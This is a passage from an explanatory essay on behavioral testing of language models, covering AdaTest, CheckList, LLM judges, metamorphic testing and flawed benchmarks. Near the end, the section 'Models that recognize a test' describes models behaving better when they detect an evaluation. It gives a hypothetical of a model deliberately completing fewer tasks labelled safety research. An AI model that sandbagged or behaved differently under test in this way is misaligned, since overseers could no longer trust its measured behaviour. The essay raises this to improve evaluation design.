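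4. The user reads only the top few, discards the invalid ones and files the rest by topic.
5. The program builds the next prompt from the enlarged collection.

Ribeiro and Lundberg tried this on Microsoft's commercial sentiment system, starting from CheckList sentences like "I am a black woman" that the system had handled correctly. The first round produced "I am a racial minority", a neutral statement that the system rated negative. GPT-3 also proposed "I am tired of being silenced", which the system correctly rated negative, so the user discarded it. The user then made a subtopic for immigration, where the system had only come close to failing, and asked for more tests there.

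The loop can start from sentences the model gets right because each prompt favors the tests that came closest to failing. In a later study, one participant accepted four complaints about food in turn, and the model rated each one more positive than the last. It gave "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive, a sentence about a disappointing pizza 0.28, one about a disappointing plate of snails 0.6, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" 0.94.

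### Failures per minute

The first user study had ten participants with a background in machine learning and language processing. They tested the Microsoft system and GPT-2, an older language model used here to suggest the next word of a text. Each person did eight tasks of eight minutes, covering two topics per model with both AdaTest and CheckList. The order of the tools was random, and CheckList had a matching interface that showed the model's response immediately. Across the 80 sessions, a participant found fewer failures with AdaTest only once, by a single test.

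The second study had 24 participants with no technical background, half progressive and half conservative. They looked for political statements that they would consider acceptable to post but that Perspective, the moderation tool, rated toxic. The study compared AdaTest with an improved version of Dynabench, a platform where people type examples and see whether the model gets them wrong. The rates below come from Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs*.

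| Participants and topic | Failures per minute with the older tool | With AdaTest |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, clearly positive sentences | 0.3 | 2 |
| Experts, negated positive sentences | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experts, stereotypes about Muslims | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Experts, stereotypes about African Americans | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Non-experts, political opinions | 0.15 | 1.5 |

The gain is about fivefold for experts and tenfold for non-experts, but the tenfold figure is less certain. For each topic, the non-experts always spent five minutes on the Dynabench-like tool before spending ten on AdaTest, so they already knew something about the model when they started using AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate from how much people improved between their first and second topics that learning could explain a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

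The researchers also counted failing sentences rather than separate faults. They removed near-duplicates, but searching for variations on earlier failures can still produce many sentences that share one cause. A failure is also valid only if the person writing the test is right about the correct answer. When participants wrote tests on behalf of the opposite political side, raters from that side accepted them half as often as tests written by its own members.

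### Failures where CheckList had found almost none

Ribeiro and colleagues had covered both sentiment topics in their CheckList tests of the same Microsoft system. The system failed 4% of the cases in a test that included clearly positive sentences and 0% of the cases with negated positives. Participants using AdaTest found many failures on both topics within minutes. The system rated "I really like this place" neutral, "Everything was freaking sensational" negative, and "I didn't think the food was that good" positive.

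Microsoft may have changed the system between the two studies. But within the later study, small differences in wording reversed its answers, so it will pass a template that happens to use wording it handles correctly. It got "I really liked this place" right and "I really like this place" wrong. It also correctly rated "I will not be coming back" negative, but switched to positive when the sentence continued with "I am sure I can find a better place".

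This is the most important result for Ribeiro's larger argument, and it counts against his own earlier method as well as benchmarks. A failure rate of 0% describes only the sentences in the test, just as held-out accuracy describes only text from one collection effort. Either score can reassure a developer about inputs it never covered. But the AdaTest failures don't prove that the true failure rate was high. A determined search could still find many failures in a system that failed on only 1% of clearly positive sentences.

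### Repair and retest

In AdaTest's second loop, the user repairs the model by training it further on the tests it failed, mixed with original training data, and then runs the testing loop again on the new version. As in the 2019 retraining, tests used for training can no longer be used to measure the repair, but with AdaTest the user can easily make new ones.

Retesting matters because repairs tend to overcorrect. Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a RoBERTa sentiment model on neutral sentences about immigration that it had wrongly rated negative. The new version passed those tests but rated almost every sentence about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". They added these failures to the training data, and the retrained model handled both kinds of sentence. Microsoft concedes that other shortcuts may remain after such a repair.

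The researchers compared AdaTest with data augmentation from CheckList templates by repairing two RoBERTa models, one for duplicate questions and one for sentiment. For each task, they chose six topics on which the model did badly. For each topic, they trained the model on either 50 template sentences or the tests from several rounds of AdaTest, which averaged 42 for duplicate questions and 56 for sentiment. The table gives accuracy after training on all six topics. PAWS is a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, and DynaSent is a difficult sentiment benchmark.

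| Test set | Before repair | With CheckList data | With AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, held-out | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| PAWS | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, held-out | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| DynaSent | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

On the duplicate-question task, held-out accuracy did not show which repair helped and which did harm. The two repaired models differ by 0.1 points in held-out accuracy and by 20.9 points on PAWS. The PAWS result is better evidence than the 2019 retraining results, because neither AdaTest nor the templates produced the PAWS examples. The better model's PAWS accuracy is still modest in absolute terms, since random guessing would score about 50% on a task with two answers.

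Training on template data did harm because models learned shortcuts from it. One CheckList test pairs questions like "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?", which are duplicates. A model trained on such pairs also began to treat "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. Training on data from only the first round of AdaTest also tended to cause failures on other topics, so AdaTest's advantage can't come only from GPT-3's more varied sentences. Tests in the later rounds caught the shortcuts that the first round had introduced.

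One product team used AdaTest on a model that picked out tasks in emails and meeting notes. After three months of work, including CheckList tests and extra data from GPT-3, the model had an F1 score of 0.66 on data from new sources. Two team members then tested it with AdaTest for an hour, and one spent about three more hours fixing the model. The score rose to 0.77, with a similar gain on a second new dataset. The team found failures it thought it had already fixed, such as treating "John will wait for the decision" as a task. With only one team and no control group, some of the gain may reflect what its members had learned in the previous three months.

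### Why these tests can't show how often a model fails

AdaTest looks for sentences the model is likely to fail on, so the failure rate on its tests is a poor estimate of the failure rate on all inputs. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, describes the extreme case, a test set made up entirely of a model's failures. If a model makes any mistakes at all, someone can build a set on which it scores zero. Someone could also build such a set for a careful human annotator, who will sometimes disagree with the majority label.

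Statisticians can correct for selective testing under certain conditions. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, wanted to estimate a model's error from as few labeled examples as possible, and so picked examples on which they expected large errors. A plain average over such examples overstates the error. The remedy is to give less weight to examples that had a high chance of selection. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

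estimated failure rate = (1/M) · Σ failᵢ / (N · qᵢ)

Here N is the number of inputs in the pool, M is the number of tests drawn from it, qᵢ is the probability of drawing input i at each draw, and failᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sentences in a pool contain a negation, and the model fails on half of those and on nothing else. The true failure rate is 5%. A tester who draws half the tests from the negated sentences will see about 25% fail. Each negated sentence has a 0.5/100 = 0.005 probability of being picked at each draw, so each failure counts as 1/(1,000 × 0.005) = 0.2, which brings the estimate back to 5%. Kossen and colleagues use a version that never picks the same input twice. In 1,000 simulated trials, *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) also found that the plain average was biased and that weighting brought the average error close to zero.

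AdaTest has no way to make this correction. GPT-3 generates the sentences, so there is no fixed pool, and nobody knows the probability that GPT-3 would generate a given sentence and a user would keep it.

Comparisons between models also become less reliable. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that examples written to defeat one model tend to hurt that model more than others. In the immigration tests, Google's system passed all the tests that had grown out of Microsoft's failures, but after one more round of suggestions it rated "I am an immigrant myself" negative. Amazon's system passed the enlarged set and then failed on "I am a DREAMer". A ranking based on the original tests would have penalized Microsoft for being the first target.

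### AdaVision: fresh examples for each topic

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco, Lundberg, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to images. In its tool, AdaVision, a user describes a group of images, such as "stop sign", and the program retrieves matches from a collection of five billion images. The user marks the ones the model gets wrong, and the next search favors similar images. Forty participants found nearly twice as many failures this way as with a version that searched by description alone. For example, they found that one classifier tended to label any picture of a kitchen counter "microwave".

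The researchers then measured failure rates on images that no user had seen during testing. They took 30 topics from AdaVision sessions and labeled the first 50 relevant images for each. The classifier failed on 28.5% of these, compared with 1.3% of plain photographs of the same objects. Because nobody had picked the new images for making the classifier fail, 28.5% is a fairer estimate of the failure rate within those topics, though it doesn't show how common such images are.

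Training on 600 images from these topics raised accuracy on other images of the same kind from 72.6% to 91.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. But training instead on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects raised the 72.6% to 82.5%, so about half of the gain did not depend on finding failures.

### AdaTest++: organizing the search

AdaTest still left users to choose the topics and keep track of what they had covered. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, watched six experts on algorithmic harm as they searched for failures, and turned their strategies into reusable requests to the language model. The new version, AdaTest++, also lets users ask for tests in their own words, shows all topics as a tree with counts of passes and failures, and adds the label "Not sure".

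Six industry practitioners each spent half an hour using it to test either a sentiment system or a question-answering bot. They found failures at a rate of 0.83 per minute, across 26 topics. That rate is within the range of the original AdaTest study, where participants had the easier job of exploring a topic chosen for them. Nobody used the original tool for comparison, so the study didn't measure how much the new features helped.

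Rastogi and colleagues found confirmation bias in how people searched. Two participants who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic ignored the sums it got right. Another asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but never tried unbiased sentences about them, which would have shown whether the mere mention of Mormons affected the rating. The researchers suggest that future tools should help users look for counterevidence.

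### CoDev: what the repairs had missed

Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped repairing a topic when new failures became hard to find. In *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, Khani and Ribeiro (2023) tested whether this was too early to stop, using a tool called CoDev (renamed CoAlign in the published version, *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*). CoDev trains a small local model on one concept, such as the rule that mentioning a religion does not make a sentence positive or negative, and a global model on the original data and all the concepts together. GPT-3 writes sentences on which the two models are likely to disagree, and the user labels them. Each label corrects whichever model was wrong, and the process repeats until the disagreements stop.

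Khani and Ribeiro applied this to six duplicate-question concepts that AdaTest users had already repaired. They quickly found about five further kinds of failure per concept, each with many examples. The repaired model treated "How can I become a mysterious person?" and "How can I become someone with no mystery?" as duplicates. It also failed to match becoming "a blind person" with becoming someone who has lost their sight. So the users had struggled to find more failures because their search was limited, and the model was worse than they believed.

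One repair could also undo another. For one pair of concepts, the researchers examined 50 sentences on which the model's answer changed after it learned the second concept. With AdaTest's data, 24 of the changes made a right answer wrong and 2 did the reverse. With CoDev's data, the figures were 7 and 5.

CoDev's stopping rule can fail because the local and global models may agree on a wrong answer, so the program also shows users some sentences on which the models agree. In a pilot study with four users, the disagreements gradually shifted to sentences like "Alice prays for ISIS", until the users could no longer decide on the right label.

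## Large language models: Ribeiro's revised position and the evidence to 2026

CheckList and AdaTest mostly tested classifiers, whose answers are easy to check because each is one of a few labels. A chatbot's rewrite of an email is harder to check because thousands of different versions would be acceptable. In *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2023) addressed this problem for developers who build applications on large language models such as ChatGPT.

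### Properties instead of right answers

Ribeiro and Lundberg advise developers to test a specific application, since ChatGPT can do too many things to test in the abstract. Their example is an email assistant in which the user highlights some text and types an instruction such as "make it more concise", and ChatGPT carries it out. The developer has no labeled dataset for such a tool and doesn't know what users will ask of it.

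A tester can still write down properties that any correct output must satisfy. A shortened email, for example, must be shorter than the draft and keep the important information. Other properties link two outputs, as in CheckList's invariance and directional tests. Adding "please" to an instruction should leave the content roughly the same, and "much more concise" should have a stronger effect than "more concise".

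A program can compare lengths, but it can't easily check whether a shortened email has lost something important, so Ribeiro and Lundberg ask ChatGPT itself a yes-or-no question. They argue that a model may be able to judge a text it could not have written, because judging doesn't require planning ahead and the model can check the requirements one at a time instead of satisfying them all at once.

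Ribeiro and Lundberg want an LLM judge to have high precision, meaning that it is usually right when it reports a failure. A judge that misses some failures only makes the test less thorough, but developers stop trusting a test that raises false alarms. LLM judges don't meet this standard on some questions. When Ribeiro and Lundberg asked GPT-4 which of two models had done better on a quadratic equation, it could not reliably pick the right one, even for an equation it could solve itself.

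### The email assistant

For the demonstration they collected 60 emails, 30 written by ChatGPT and 30 from a public set of Enron emails. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Property | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decline politely | The reply is a polite way of saying no | 53.3% (32 of 60) |
| Shorten the email | The short version keeps all the important information | 8.3% (5 of 60) |
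| Shorten new emails generated from those failures | The same | 23.5% |
| List action items, with the instruction worded in two ways | Both lists have the same content | 16.7% (10 of 60) |
| List action items in emails with a planted reminder to water the plants | The list mentions watering the plants | 40% (4 of 10) |

In most of the failures at declining, ChatGPT wrote no reply at all, so politeness was not the problem. A better prompt might fix that, so these failure rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. The 16.7% comes from a single rewording, from "Extract any action items" to "List any action items", with small changes to the rest of the sentence.

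The 23.5% failure rate comes from a quick imitation of AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg showed ChatGPT the emails that had lost information, asked what they had in common, and requested 20 more that the tool would fail on. If ChatGPT supplied 20 or fewer, 23.5% must be 4 failures in 17. The difference between 5 in 60 and 4 in 17 could easily be chance, and Ribeiro and Lundberg say they have too little data to know whether the pattern is real. The exercise shows how to test an application, but it used one deliberately simple prompt and a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence of how well email assistants work.

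### What Ribeiro took back

CheckList gave testers a list of capabilities, such as negation, and assumed that they already knew what users would do with the system. Ribeiro and Lundberg now call this "a terrible assumption". In their experience, developers start with only a vague idea of how the system will be used, and often find while writing tests that their definitions are fuzzy or that they are building the wrong tool.

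They therefore add a first step in which a language model suggests use cases. Precision matters little here because a person can ignore bad suggestions, but nobody will test a use case that is missing from the list. ChatGPT suggested that the assistant could offer ideas for answering an email, which Ribeiro and Lundberg had not thought of even though they were using ChatGPT to generate ideas at the time.

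A later tool automates much of the rest of the process but doesn't close this gap. *PromptPex*, by Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to extract rules from a developer's prompt, such as "return only the part of speech tag". It then generates inputs to test those rules, runs them on several models and uses a language model to judge whether each output complies. On 22 prompts and four models, its tests produced more rule-breaking outputs than a simpler generator's tests did. One older model, for instance, often put "Output:" before the tag, which could break a program designed to read the tag alone. But the rules come from the prompt, so PromptPex can't test for a requirement that the developer forgot to write down, unless someone adds it by hand.

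The essay also says that testing "does not replace benchmarks", which was CheckList's position too. In the same year, Ribeiro and Lundberg wrote *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4, with 12 others. They relied largely on new problems, partly because they had to assume that the model had seen existing benchmarks in training. Ribeiro does not appear to have published a general statement on testing since 2023, so the essay is the latest version of his view.

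### Failures behind a high score

The largest study of this kind of testing on language models is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier research, such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer", and implemented 36 of them. They ran about 560,000 tests on three models from 2023 and 2024, including a version of GPT-4. On average, the models violated the relation in 18% of the tests. The original inputs also had labels, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of check:

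| | Relation held | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 53% | 11% |
| Original answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

Held-out accuracy counts every case in the top row as a success, but the model failed in about one in six of them (11 out of 64) once the input changed. This supports the complaint that accuracy hides failures. The test can also miss errors that accuracy catches, since in the 27% the model passed it with a wrong answer.

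These rates are too high, however, because many violations were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. Sometimes the program had damaged the input, as when it misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile. In other cases, the program that compared answers didn't recognize two ways of saying "unknown" as equivalent.

Newer models show a clearer gap between accuracy and consistency. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of logic questions, each with an original question and logically controlled rewordings.

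| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Consistency within families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4 and its smaller version tie for the best accuracy but differ by 26 points in consistency. The smaller model did worst on contrapositives, where "if A, then B" becomes "if not B, then not A", with a consistency of 72.4%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would also turn off high reasoning effort for this model, losing 25 points of consistency to gain 3 of accuracy. Across the seven rows, the rankings by accuracy and consistency are almost unrelated. This is good evidence for the complaint about ranking, although the accuracy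 scores are so close that a few questions could reorder them.

The same results are a reason not to assume that the failures of 2020 persist. Consistency on double negatives ranged from 84.6% to 98.0%, whereas BERT and the commercial systems had failed 74% to 100% of CheckList's interrupted negations. The tasks differ, so the figures don't measure progress, but the newer ones show no sign of widespread failure on negation. Nobody appears to have rerun the original CheckList suites on models from late 2026.

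*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a rerun of the CheckList study. It adapted CheckList's capabilities to test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 50 items per task. In question answering, the models did worst on negation, passing only 60% to 68% of those tests when given no background text.

Some of these failures may be faults in the tests. Racharak and colleagues expected the answer to reverse when "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" became "Would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?" But "not uncommon" means fairly common, so a model that correctly gives the same answer to both questions fails. They also report possible gender bias because GPT-4o changed its answer when a question about seating every US Chief Justice on an airliner became one about every female Chief Justice. No woman had held that office,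 so the two questions are not equivalent.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max on 40 cases containing contradictions. Only GPT-5 abandoned judgments it had previously got right, and it did so in five cases. That is too few to estimate a failure rate, but a developer could use them to decide what to examine next.

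### When the benchmark is at fault

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

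The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

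OpenAI also found that solutions had leaked into training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. Leaks raise a score and faulty tests lower it, so the reported score could be too high or too low. Leaks go beyond Ribeiro's original complaint, in which he assumed that the test examples were new to the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

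But the episode only partly supports Ribeiro. The hidden tests were ordinary software tests, the kind he wants to borrow, and experts had already screened them once. OpenAI responded by recommending another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and investing in privately written ones.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting them gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One benchmark they discuss uses questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

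Two of their recommendations resemble CheckList. They advise benchmark builders to measure the parts of a complex skill separately and to include variations known to cause model errors, such as rewordings of the same question. The review shows that many benchmarks lack support, but it doesn't show that their scores mislead.

### The case for a single score

The strongest evidence against Ribeiro's complaints is that different benchmarks mostly rank models similarly. If accuracy ranked models badly, these rankings should often differ. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the figure was nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as for those in the same one (0.79). If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put about 77% of model pairs in the same order.

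Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. One weighted sum of the scores accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Zhu then left out each of four benchmarks meant to represent paid work, one at a time, and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the missing scores. A three-factor summary explained 81%, but this gain disappeared with another family of prediction methods. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

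Part of this agreement arises because the models span several generations. Newer and larger models tend to do better at everything, so almost any test will rank a 2026 model above one from 2023. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. Kearns (2026) concluded in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main factor on an older leaderboard was apparently a proxy for model size. A total score is therefore less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month than the correlations suggest.

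A single score also leaves out some differences between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component accounts for about half the variance in scores, and a weaker second one distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and mathematics. The author considers two explanations for the main component. Models may have one deep ability that helps with every task, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once. In the second case, a high overall score would be weak evidence about a skill that no developer had worked on.

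These analyses seriously weaken the complaint about ranking when models' scores are far apart. They don't address the complaint that a score hides where a model fails, because they use only total scores. They also compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so they can't show whether accuracy overstates performance in actual use.

### Judges that raise false alarms

Properties are useful only if someone can check them cheaply, which for free text usually means relying on another model. How far to trust its alarms depends on the judge and on how often the tested model fails:

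share of alarms that are real = f·s / (f·s + (1 − f)·a)

Here f is the true failure rate, s is the share of failures that the judge catches, and a is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. If a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs, and the tested model fails 20% of the time, then 82% of the flagged outputs are real failures. For a model that fails only 2% of the time, that share drops to 27%, and the measured failure rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. So a judge that was precise enough for a 2023 model may be too unreliable for its successors. In the email example, such a judge would give a failure rate of about 5% even if ChatGPT had shortened every email perfectly.

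Ribeiro and Lundberg prefer missed failures to false alarms, which makes sense for finding bugs. This preference is less suitable when a team uses a test to decide whether a system is safe to release, because each missed failure then counts as a pass. Misses are especially likely if the judge shares the tested model's blind spots. In the essay, ChatGPT wrote half the emails, carried out the instructions and judged the results. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own study, where one of the three tested models also wrote many of the rewordings. A team can estimate both kinds of error by having people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including the passes.

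### Models that recognize a test

Ribeiro's early papers tested classifiers, and testers had no reason to worry that these models would detect a test and behave differently. Large language models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, passing may not predict how it will behave in use. Tests built from short artificial sentences, like CheckList's, are probably easier to detect than tests built from real requests.

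Paired tests can still be informative here because they compare two conditions. Suppose a tester gives a model equally difficult coding tasks under two descriptions. The model completes 30% when the tester calls the tasks safety research and 45% when the tester calls them research on making models more capable. Someone who saw only the 30% might conclude that the tasks were hard.

Such a comparison is a kind of invariance test, since only the description changes and the success rate should stay the same. But it can miss a problem if the model recognizes both versions as tests and behaves equally well in each.

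### Tests before failures

In July 2026, Chang, Shen and colleagues, mainly at NVIDIA, argued in the position paper *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* that developers should organize their work around tests. Most teams wait for a deployed system to fail and then repair only that failure. A driving system that has learned to stop for a parked fire truck may still fail to stop for a parked school bus. The researchers propose mapping each failure to a broader requirement, such as yielding to public service vehicles, and repairing every case it covers.

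They compare the two strategies in a simple model with M failing scenarios, divided equally into K groups. Each round reveals one random scenario. A repair succeeds with probability p_R for a single scenario and p_P for a whole group. With H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, the expected number of rounds until nothing fails is:

- one scenario at a time: (M / p_R) · H_M
- one group at a time: (K / p_P) · H_K

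With 1,000 scenarios in 50 groups, and success rates of 90% for single repairs and 45% for group repairs, repairing single scenarios takes about 8,300 rounds and repairing groups takes about 500. The saving depends on one successful repair being able to fix a whole group. This is doubtful because models trained on CheckList's tests in earlier work did not always improve on other tests. Chang and colleagues accept that the advantage shrinks if failures don't fall into meaningful groups or if group repairs are much harder.

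They cite CheckList and AdaTest, and call behavioral testing "closer to a proactive framing" than methods that start from observed errors, because testers write the tests before all the failures have appeared. The first open problem they list is how to discover all the conditions a system must handle, the gap that Ribeiro and Lundberg had admitted in CheckList three years earlier.
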